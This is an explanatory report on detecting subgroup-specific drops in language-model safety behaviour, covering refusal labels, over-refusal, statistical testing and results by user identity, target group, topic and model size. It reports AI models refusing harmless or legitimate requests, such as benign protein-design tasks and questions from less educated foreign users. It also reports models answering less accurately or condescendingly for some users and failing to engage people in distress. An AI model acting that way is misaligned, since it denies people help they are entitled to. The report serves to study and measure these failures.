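# Detecting subgroup-specific drops in safety behaviour across language model sizes and versions

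## What a subgroup-specific drop is

Developers train language models to handle risky requests with care, usually by refusing but sometimes by giving a safe answer or pointing the user towards help. A subgroup-specific drop is a fall, from one model to another, in how often the model does this for one subgroup of interactions. Interactions in a subgroup share a feature, such as who is asking, which people the request concerns, its language or its topic. The average over all requests can rise while one subgroup's rate falls, so a developer who watches only the average will miss the drop. Most methods for finding drops use fixed sets of test requests, though some start from spontaneous reports, the complaints that users send in unprompted.

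### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict the next fragment of text, using trillions of fragments. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for an open family of models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards some of the model's own answers more than others. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests at any of these stages.

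In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at successive stages of training. They sent it harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and used a judge model, a second language model that labels responses, to identify unsafe answers. The base model answered 39.0% of the requests unsafely. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%, but preference tuning raised it again, and the rate for the finished Instruct model was 3.9%. On another test set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8% by the end of training.

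*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports, however, that the same base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts in another test set, XSTest, before any post-training. This may be because Olmo's developers mix some instruction data into the later part of base training.

### Sizes and versions

A size is one of several models in a family that differ in their number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. Sizes can also differ in how they were trained. The Qwen Team post-trained its smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, so a safety difference between a small and a large Qwen3 model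 may come from this difference in training.

A version is a dated release of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) explains that product names are a poor guide to versions, because "GPT-5" denotes a product line, while a snapshot identifier denotes one fixed model. Many providers also offer aliases, which are stable names that point to whichever model is current. Software that has called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 has reached several successive models. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of the snapshot behind each alias.

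A model's behaviour can also change while its weights (its parameters) stay the same. A provider may revise the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a safety filter, or the rule that decides which model handles a request. Settings also affect behaviour. When Latif and colleagues switched on the step-by-step "thinking" mode of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with the same weights. A comparison of two versions should therefore use exact snapshots and the same settings for both, because otherwise the difference may have nothing to do with the new release.

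### Three labels for a response

To compare models, researchers send them the same requests and label what comes back. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models with three labels:

- **Refusal:** the model declines or evades the request.
- **Safe compliance:** the model engages without doing harm, for instance by correcting a hateful premise.
- **Harmful compliance:** the model gives harmful content in answer to a harmful request. (Al Hasan and Biswas use the term "unsafe compliance".)

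They compute two rates from these labels. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content. The two rates are nearly uncorrelated across the 21 models.

Many responses fall between labels, so each research team needs rules for classifying them. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts a disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. It counts a response that declines and then offers "general principles" as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) similarly gives harmful assistance precedence over any warning or apology around it. Both papers count a safe redirection as a refusal, though other researchers might call it safe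 compliance. If a new model version redirects users more often and turns them away less often, the refusal rate for the same responses may hold steady under one set of rules and fall under another.

A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. In the XSTest figures for the Olmo base model, 56.3% of responses to unsafe prompts were refusals and 27.3% were harmful, which leaves about one in six that were neither. The gap between the share of responses that are not refusals and the share that are harmful can be much larger. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 46.0% for the model GPT-6-Luna on a set of direct requests, yet those requests drew out harm at a mean rate of 2.7%. Different evaluators produced those two numbers, so subtracting one from the other would not show what the remaining responses contained.

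Refusal is not always the safe response. Someone who tells a model about suicidal thoughts is usually expressing distress, not asking for help with self-harm. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) therefore distinguishes declining to give harmful assistance from declining to engage with a person who needs support. On this topic, a rising refusal rate could be a drop in safety behaviour.

### Why fewer refusals need not be a drop

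Suppose a new version refuses less often than the old one. If it now answers more harmless requests, over-refusal has fallen and users are better off. If it now answers more harmful requests, whether safety has dropped depends on what it writes instead of refusing.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberate change of this kind at OpenAI. The company's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement-learning reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal earns little, so training favours a partial answer that stays within the rules or a refusal with useful alternatives. On roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the reasoning version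 of GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than its predecessor o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's intent was unclear and by 10 where it was malicious. Its safe responses were also more helpful. An evaluation that only counted refusals could have recorded this improvement as a drop in safety. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but outside reviewers who did not see the company's policy also rated GPT-5 safer on a smaller set of prompts about illicit behaviour.

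In this report, a drop is a fall in the rate of safe responses to harmful or risky requests, whether those responses are refusals or safe compliance.

### An invented example

Later sections return to this example, whose numbers are invented. It has ten groups with 100 harmful requests each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every response is either a refusal or harmful compliance.

Version 1 refuses 88 of 100 requests in every group. Version 2 refuses 94 in nine of the groups and 70 in the tenth. The overall refusal rate rises from 88% to 91.6% and harmful answers fall from 120 to 84, so a developer could truthfully announce a safer model. But in the tenth group, the refusal rate falls by 18 percentage points and harmful answers rise from 12 to 30. That group accounts for a tenth of the requests but 36% of version 2's harmful answers.

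### Gap, drop, relative drop and over-refusal

People describe several different findings as a model "getting worse for a group". Let S(g, v) be the share of harmful or risky requests in group g that model v responds to safely.

| Finding | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Two groups a and b within one model: S(a, v) − S(b, v) | 0 points in version 1; 94 − 70 = 24 points in version 2 |
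| Drop | One group across two models: S(g, 1) − S(g, 2), if above zero | 88 − 70 = 18 points for the tenth group |
| Relative drop | The other groups' change minus group g's change, if above zero | 6 − (−18) = 24 points for the tenth group |
| Rise in over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests across two models | Unknown, since the example has no harmless requests |

A gap can be measured in a single model, so it does not show that anything has changed. Airavata-7B, an Indian model in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.22% across the whole test set. An earlier Airavata might have had a worse gap or none. Gaps between topics need particular care because the requests themselves differ. Together, the models covered in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) did not comply with 95% of requests about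 violent crime, but the figure for specialised advice was only 47%. Part of that difference may arise because requests for advice are less plainly harmful.

Finding a drop requires following the same group from model to model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a topic-specific drop in Google's Gemma family. The third generation resisted harmful prompts less well than its predecessor, mainly on cybercrime and misinformation, while attacks aimed at harassment rarely succeeded in any generation. The two judge models agreed on 96.2% of refusals but only weakly on which responses were harmful, so the finding depends on the choice of judge. In a smaller case from OpenAI's report, Yuan and colleagues trained two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The newer method was about as safe as the older one on malicious prompts overall,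 but slightly worse on those about illicit activity. They argue that the extra failures were probably of low severity.

A relative drop is a group's drop compared with the change in the other groups. If version 2 had refused only 70 requests in each of the ten groups, every group would have dropped by 18 points, but none would have dropped relative to the others. The problem would then be with the release as a whole.

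Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and a rise in it can be mistaken for a safety improvement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% in Opus 4.6 to 90.9% in Opus 4.7. Nearly all of the rise came from benign tasks on human proteins, where refusals went from 33.3% to 76.6%. Both versions refused every task in the most dangerous tier, so the change blocked more legitimate biology work without stopping any more of the riskiest requests. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the results reflect the company's whole access path, including its filters, as well as the model's weights.

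A harder case for these definitions is one where every group improves but one improves far less. Suppose version 1 is unchanged, and version 2 refuses 94 requests in each of nine groups and 89 in the tenth. No group is less safe than before, so there is no drop, but there is a relative drop of 5 points and a new gap of the same size. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the decision being made. It is no reason to go back to version 1, which was worse for every group. But it does suggest that whatever improved safety elsewhere barely helped the tenth group, and a developer would want to know why.

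When groups start from different levels, whether one of them shows a relative drop can also depend on the scale. Suppose the tenth group had risen from 60% to 70% while the others rose from 88% to 94%. In percentage points, the tenth group shows no relative drop, because it gained 10 points and the others gained 6. In proportional terms it does show one, because it cut its harmful answers by only a quarter, from 40 to 30 per hundred, while the others halved theirs, from 12 to 6. Analysts need to choose the scale before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them reach either conclusion.

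### Chance and error

A hundred test requests are only a sample of what people might ask, and many models answer the same request differently each time. Measured rates therefore vary a little even when nothing has changed. A *false alarm* is a reported drop where the true rate did not fall, and a *missed drop* is a real fall that the test does not detect. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but more missed drops.

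A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured rate that shows how far chance could have moved it. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate. In the example, the usual formula for proportions (the Wilson interval) gives the tenth group a range of about 80% to 93% under version 1 and 60% to 78% under version 2, which do not overlap. In the harder case, 89 refusals give a range of 81% to 94%, and 94 refusals give 87% to 97%. These ranges overlap heavily, and 100 requests per group are too few to distinguish that difference from chance.

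Intervals can look too narrow when a test repeats prompts, because repeats of one prompt carry less information than new prompts would. The Opus intervals for benign tasks, 27.6% to 39.6% and 70.8% to 81.6%, come from 47 prompts sent five times each. The conclusion still holds under a cruder count that classifies each prompt by the majority of its five tries. By that count, 21 benign prompts switched from an answer to a refusal, and none switched from a refusal to an answer.

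*Multiple testing* is the problem that running many checks tends to produce some false alarms by chance. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. Weidener and colleagues made three pairwise comparisons among their Opus versions, so they used a threshold of 1.67% for each instead of 5%. With ten groups, the threshold would be 0.5%, and detecting a drop in any one group would require either a larger drop or a bigger test set.

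## Which subgroups are meant, and how unequally models treat them

A request can belong to a subgroup because of who sends it, whom it concerns or what it is about. If a 15-year-old asks for a joke that mocks Sikh classmates, the sender is a minor, the request concerns Sikhs and the topic is harassment. A model that handles this badly might be weak on requests from minors, on hateful requests about Sikhs or on harassment of any kind, and each weakness would need a different fix. Requests can also be grouped by language, which a later section covers.

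Researchers vary the asker by putting a short biography or a stated identity before a fixed request. They vary the people a request is about by filling the blank in a template with one group name after another. In both designs only the added text changes, so a difference in the answers must come from that text or from chance. Researchers cannot vary topics this way, because changing a question about drugs into one about privacy means writing a new question. Instead, they give each prompt a category label. OR-Bench, one of the test sets that Al Hasan and Biswas used in their audit of open models, has ten such labels, including deception, privacy and self-harm.

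### Who is asking

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) ran an early test of whether refusals depend on the user. They had GPT-3.5, then the free model behind ChatGPT, write five self-introductions for each of many identities: men and women, four ethnic groups, three age bands, liberals and conservatives, and fans of every NFL team. Each conversation opened with one introduction, followed by a sensitive request. They kept only requests that the model refused for some but not all of 22 sample personas. This selection makes differences between users easier to detect, but it also means the refusal rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

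GPT-3.5 refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the persona's politics. It refused right-leaning requests 76% of the time for liberal personas and 44% for conservative ones, and left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative personas and 40% for liberal ones. It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the persona was a minor, a woman or Asian-American.

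The demographic results for dangerous information are less reliable. Li and colleagues compared two sets of Black personas with each other, and two sets of White personas with each other, and found that refusals of these requests differed significantly between sets with the same identity. A difference between five female and five male biographies could therefore come from details unrelated to gender. It is also unclear which group is worse off, because when a request is harmful, the persona refused less often receives more harmful content.

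Refusing a harmless question is plainly a failure. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a biography before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, but those for highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China came from real PhD students, with identifying details changed. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it chose none of the answers. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but the models date from early 2024.

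| Harmless questions refused, by biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused one group much more often than the rest, namely users whose biographies combined little education with foreign origin. Neither trait had much effect alone. Comparing users by education, and then separately by origin, would have shown a refusal rate of about 7% for less educated users and about 7% for foreign users, but not that the refusals were concentrated among users with both traits.

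Claude often answered the same question correctly when the biography described a more educated user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Claude's accuracy on the science questions was also lower for less educated users. It scored 95.6% without a biography, 91.7% for a less educated American, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference across the same four conditions.

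### Users in distress

Refusal can be the wrong response to a person in crisis, so a test on this topic has to score the support a model gives. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. A reply that meets criteria worth 10 and 6 but misses one worth 4 scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. Three judge models decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion. Among 25 models, the best scored 88.4% and the median was 71.4%.

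The typical failure was an incomplete referral. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. A count of refusals would miss incomplete referrals, and a benchmark that rewards refusals would score an empty reply as safe, even though it is a worse failure. One deployed model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of all conversations, with rates of 34.2% in those about escalating agitation and 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

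Longer replies tend to receive more of the weight (the correlation within a conversation is 0.43), so a new version could score higher than an older one partly because its replies are longer.

The conversations in *DistressBench* are simulated, but *Risk and Refusal* tested eight models on real social-media posts, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Three models accounted for most of the failures to engage. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3.3% to 7.0%. On the Reddit posts, a judge model also found at least one risk, such as inattention to what the person had disclosed, in 17.8% to 63.9% of replies, depending on the model. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. A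 response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk. Someone comparing two model versions on this topic would therefore need to measure engagement and reply quality separately.

### Minors

Minors can be the users or the subject of a request, and child-safety tests often cover both. *CAREBench* (2026) measures how often replies make an early-stage risk to a child more actionable. Some of its risks, such as isolating a child from protective adults, typically involve a user other than the child. Another, unhealthy dependence on an AI system, involves a child as the user. Three judge models score each reply, and the benchmark reports the share they find unacceptable. *CAREBench* does not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every request from a child could still score well.

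*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a test that counts a refusal without guidance as a failure. The test has 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including age-appropriate language, emotional support and sensible boundaries. When the questions contained no sign that a child was asking, 25.1% of the answers from 13 models were refusals without guidance. On self-harm, 83.8% of responses were refusals of this kind. A new model version that replaced poor answers with curt refusals might therefore appear safer on *CAREBench* without improving on this test.

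Across all models in *DistressBench*, conversations with users under 18 scored 0.707 and those with adults scored 0.710. Only 2 of the 25 models had a significant gap, of about 0.03 in favour of adults. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the criteria for younger users did not require the resources that minors need, so a model could have passed even if it gave children a referral suited only to adults.

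### What a stated identity shows about real users

Few people introduce themselves before asking a question. Li and colleagues call their set-up artificial and point out that developers may have trained ChatGPT specifically against overt bias in this situation. Subtler cues, such as dialect, might produce stronger or weaker effects. Memory features make the set-up less artificial, since ChatGPT can store personal details and use them in later conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also cite evidence that models infer a user's age, gender and education from writing style. Biography tests therefore show how a model uses identity information it has been given, but not how often it has such information or whether it treats an inferred identity like a stated one.

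Arif and colleagues presented each of the children's questions in three ways: with no cue, with wording that implied a child, and with an instruction stating that the user was aged 7 to 11. Compared with no cue, an implied child raised the average score by 0.887 points on the five-point scale and a stated age raised it by 1.667. All 13 models improved in this order. Some of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the judge held every answer to a child's standard, even when an adult might have sent the question. But a child who never mentions their age may send the same question. A developer who tested only with stated ages would overestimate safety for such children, and would not notice if a new version became worse at recognising a child from the wording.

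A group can be worse off even when a model treats everyone alike. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores for health and financial advice when the judge has information about the user's circumstances and when it does not. With that information, the judge rated advice to highly vulnerable users 3 out of 7, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding up to five facts about the user to the model's prompt raised this to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the information. A biography test would find no gap if every user received the same advice, even if it were dangerous for some of them. To find such cases, researchers have to tell the judge who the user is, whether or not they tell the model.

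### Whom the request concerns

When a request is about a group of people, the prompt usually names the group, so hidden identity is less of a problem. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) took 800 harmful request templates from an existing dataset and filled in each one with 41 different groups in turn, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter both off and on. Every group appeared in the same 800 requests, so no group could look better protected merely because its requests were more blatant.

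Across models, harmful requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews drew the most refusals within their categories, while those about Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists drew the fewest. The differences were statistically significant in every model and category except gender in GPT-4o. Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combined identities on half of the templates. When they paired a group that drew many refusals with one that drew few, the refusal rate generally did not differ significantly from the rate for the high-refusal group alone.

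In this study, historically marginalised groups tended to get more protection. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that a model should judge a request by its content and intent, whichever group it names. However, the same insult may do more damage to some groups than to others, and the study did not measure severity. Compared with human annotations, the automatic labelling was very accurate for full refusals, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false ones) of about 98%. It scored only 52% to 58% on compliance and 53% to 55% on partial refusals, which limits how finely the results can be read. The study did not compare two versions of any model, so its findings are gaps between groups, not drops between versions.

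### The audit of 21 open models

The largest body of figures on groups of people comes from the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. It covers 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although the results tables list 22. The models answered four sets of English prompts:

- ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts concerning 13 groups, half of them toxic.
- OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 toxic ones.
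- XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, many in closely matched pairs.
- BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

The near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance described in the previous section was −0.032 (p = 0.89). On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% on both measures. This correlation is across models, so the two rates could still move together when a developer retrains a single model.

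Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled all of the more than 7 million responses. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One author inspected 50 XSTest responses described as disagreements, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Both counts cannot be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, because at most one judge can match the human label each time. The check therefore does not settle which judge to trust, and the group results below use only the Llama judge's labels.

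Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect racial and religious groups well but fail people with disabilities. Their evidence for the claim about disability is thin. The 8.99% rate on mental disability, given earlier, comes only from Airavata, and no other model in their table clearly did worst on that group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate on mental disability, at 0.05%, and its highest on prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%. Four models, including Jais-7B at 3.80%, did worst on prompts about women. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the least protected group varies from model to model.

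Over-refusal also varied by group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. In one case, its predecessor Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who had written only that they were proud of their Jewish heritage.

### Adjusting for the number of toxic prompts

Models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones. If a test set has more toxic prompts about one group than about another, the first group will show a higher refusal rate even when the model treats both alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this with an adjusted refusal rate for each group C:

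adjusted rate(C) = P(refusal | C, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | C, harmless) × P(harmless)

Each product is the model's refusal rate for group C on one kind of prompt times that kind's share of the whole test set, rather than its share of group C's prompts. Epidemiologists use the same method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in towns with different age structures.

Suppose half of all prompts in a test set are toxic, and a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. Group A's prompts are 60% toxic and group B's are 40% toxic. The observed refusal rates are:

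- Group A: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%
- Group B: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%

The adjusted rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% for both, so the apparent 14-point gap came entirely from the mix of prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas report the difference between the observed and adjusted rates, which they call Δ. It is +7 points for group A and −7 for group B. A little algebra shows what it consists of:

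Δ = (group's toxic share − overall toxic share) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

For group A, this is 0.1 × 70 = 7 points. Δ therefore measures how far the mix of prompts distorts a group's refusal rate. The caption to the results table instead interprets positive values as over-protection and negative ones as under-protection. The example shows that this is wrong, since the model treats A and B identically. The adjusted rates are a better way to compare protection, and separate rates for toxic and harmless prompts are better still.

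The distortion was small in practice because ToxiGen is fairly balanced. The largest value for Llama-3-8B was 1.16 points. For Teuken-7B, the text reports 2.16 points, but the table shows no value above 0.88. The adjustment also has only two categories, so it cannot correct for differences in how blatant each group's toxic prompts are. Khorramrouz and Levy's templates avoid that problem by using the same requests for every group.

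### The same families across generations

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal and compliance stay stable across generations of a model family. The figures for the smaller Llama and Qwen models show how far this is true.

| Model | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 0.03% | 10.38% | 0.00% |
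| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 0.05% | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 0.11% | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24% | 0.02% | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67% | 0.02% | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.01% | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Every Llama model here refused more harmless prompts than any Qwen model, but the rates also changed a good deal within each family. Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama's over-refusal on ToxiGen as going from 6.62% to 8.61%, which omits the 17.08% in between. They found no statistically significant difference between families (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), though they had few generations to compare. They suggest that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family, which may be adequate for a rough description but is not reliable for detecting drops.

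The same tables show how changes between model generations differed by group, which the audit does not discuss. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers to toxic prompts rose from 0.01% to 0.19% for prompts about Jewish people and from 0.02% to 0.16% for those about Latinos. It barely changed for prompts about Muslims, going from 0.03% to 0.04%. ToxiGen has 19,542 prompts about Jewish people. If about half are toxic, harmful answers for that group rose from roughly 1 to roughly 19, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the increase is only 0.18 percentage points, and the two judges differed by far more than this on the newer model as a whole. The Llama judge found harmful answers to 0.11% of all toxic prompts, and the Qwen judge to 1.12%.

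## Whether larger models protect every group better

Tests of released models do not consistently show that larger models protect every group better, even though larger models follow instructions better and have broader knowledge. In Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, the largest model tested resists more hateful requests than the smallest, but the improvement is much greater for some target groups than for others. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the largest model gives more unsafe answers than the smallest on almost every topic.

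### Unequal gains in MiJaBench

MiJaBench is a set of 43,961 adversarial prompts, each written to get past a model's safety training and elicit hateful text about a particular group. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) sent them to 14 models: four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The prompts cover 16 target groups, 13 in English and 9 in Portuguese, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. Three judge models voted on whether each response was safe.

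The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model resisted 16% of English prompts, compared with 2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation across groups, roughly the typical distance between a group's rate and the average, rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model resisted 31% of prompts about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% of those about people with physical disabilities.

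| Model | Average resisted | Standard deviation across groups | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 2% | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16% | 0.062 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 24% | nearly 0.095 | about 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 36% | 0.059 | 0.16 |

Brito and colleagues conclude that scale magnifies bias, arguing that the extra capacity of larger models goes to groups prominent in American public debate. The standard deviation also rises with size in the Gemma-3 and Llama 3 families, and in all three families when the prompts are in Portuguese.

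The Llama-3.2 model in the last row has only 1 billion parameters, but it resisted more than twice as many prompts as the 32B Qwen-3 model. The two models had similar standard deviations, so Llama's was much smaller relative to its average. Brito and colleagues treat this result as proof that large disparities are avoidable. It also suggests that differences between developers can matter more than a thirtyfold difference in size.

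### Whether the disability groups lost protection

We need the disability groups' rates in the 1.7B model to tell whether they fell outright or only relative to other groups. Brito and colleagues show each group's rate for that model only in a chart, but the model's average and standard deviation limit what those rates can be.

For a given standard deviation, one of thirteen groups can be furthest from the average when the other twelve all have the same rate. With a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, that distance is at most 0.4 × √12, or about 1.4 points, so no group's rate can exceed about 3.4%, or about 4% allowing for rounding. The 32B model resisted 7% and 8% of the prompts about the two disability groups, so those rates must have risen by at least 3 and 4 points.

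Mental disability dropped only relative to the other groups. If its rate started near 2%, it gained about 5 points while the other twelve groups gained nearly 15 on average, a relative drop of about 10 points. The group also lagged in proportional terms, as its rate rose about three and a half times while the average rate rose eightfold.

The prompts may explain some of the difference. Khorramrouz and Levy put every group's name into the same templates, but Brito and colleagues built each group's prompts from a separate set of hateful statements. Every model size received the same prompts, so differences in wording alone cannot explain why the gap widened. But if the prompts about Black people were more blatant, a larger model that was better at recognizing blatant hatred would improve most for that group, even if the group named in a prompt had no effect on its response.

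### Floor and ceiling effects

A *floor effect* occurs when rates are so close to zero that groups have little room to differ. For the 1.7B model, no group's rate could be more than 2 points below the average, because rates cannot fall below zero. For the 32B model, the rate for mental disability was 9 points below the average. Part of the growth in the standard deviation therefore comes from the rise in the average.

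If two groups start at 1.5% and 2.5% and both rates rise eightfold, to 12% and 20%, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 8, although neither rate has risen proportionally more than the other. An even eightfold rise across all the Qwen-3 groups would have raised the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.032. The observed standard deviation was 0.062, more than fifteen times the starting value, but the spread relative to the average about doubled.

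With 2,000 prompts per group and an average of 2%, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.003 even if the model treated every group identically, so most of the spread in the 1.7B model may be noise. Removing this chance variation leaves a spread of about 0.0025 for the 1.7B model and 0.061 for the 32B model. Relative to the average, the spread then roughly triples from the smaller model to the larger one, instead of doubling. This supports the claim that the larger model's protection is less even, but the published figures are too coarsely rounded for a precise estimate.

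Labelling errors also make the 1.7B model a poor baseline for any measure of disparity. The judges' majority vote was wrong on 8.7% of the English responses that people also labelled. The model resists only 2% of prompts, so mistaken labels could account for much of that rate.

The large differences in the 32B model are more reliable. Brito and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the prompts, and the margin of error on each group's deviation from the average was at most 2.5 points. Their summary contradicts itself by reporting that about 31% of the English intervals included zero but that no deviation changed sign during resampling. If an interval includes zero, some resamples should have changed the deviation's sign. This casts doubt on the results for groups close to the average, but not for those 8 or 15 points away.

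A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top of the scale. If a future model resisted 99% of prompts about Black people and 95% of those about people with mental disabilities, the gap would be 4 points, compared with 24 in the 32B model. But the second group's failure rate would be five times the first's, whereas in the 32B model the rates are 93% and 69%, a ratio of about 1.3. The disparity would therefore shrink if measured by the gap in points but grow if measured by the ratio of failures. Log-odds, which a later section uses to test for drops, treat the two ends of the scale alike. Publishing every group's rate at each size would let readers check any of these measures.

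### Identity and false refusals

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that identity affects refusals less as models become more capable, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They gave 16 models one of 15 personas, such as a Black person, a transgender woman or a Muslim person, then asked them to judge whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was. These classification tasks were harmless, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

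Across all models, refusals were most common on the offensiveness task (14.68%) and least common on the sentence task (1.37%). Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, Black personas drew the most refusals (14.67%) and able-bodied personas the fewest (4.24%). White personas drew the second most (12.34%), so high refusal rates were not limited to disadvantaged groups.

In this study, "more capable" mostly means newer. Comparing sizes within a version shows no consistent direction:

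| Version | Refusals on the offensiveness task, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 76.54% (7B), 87.36% (13B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.90% (1B), 0.10% (3B) |
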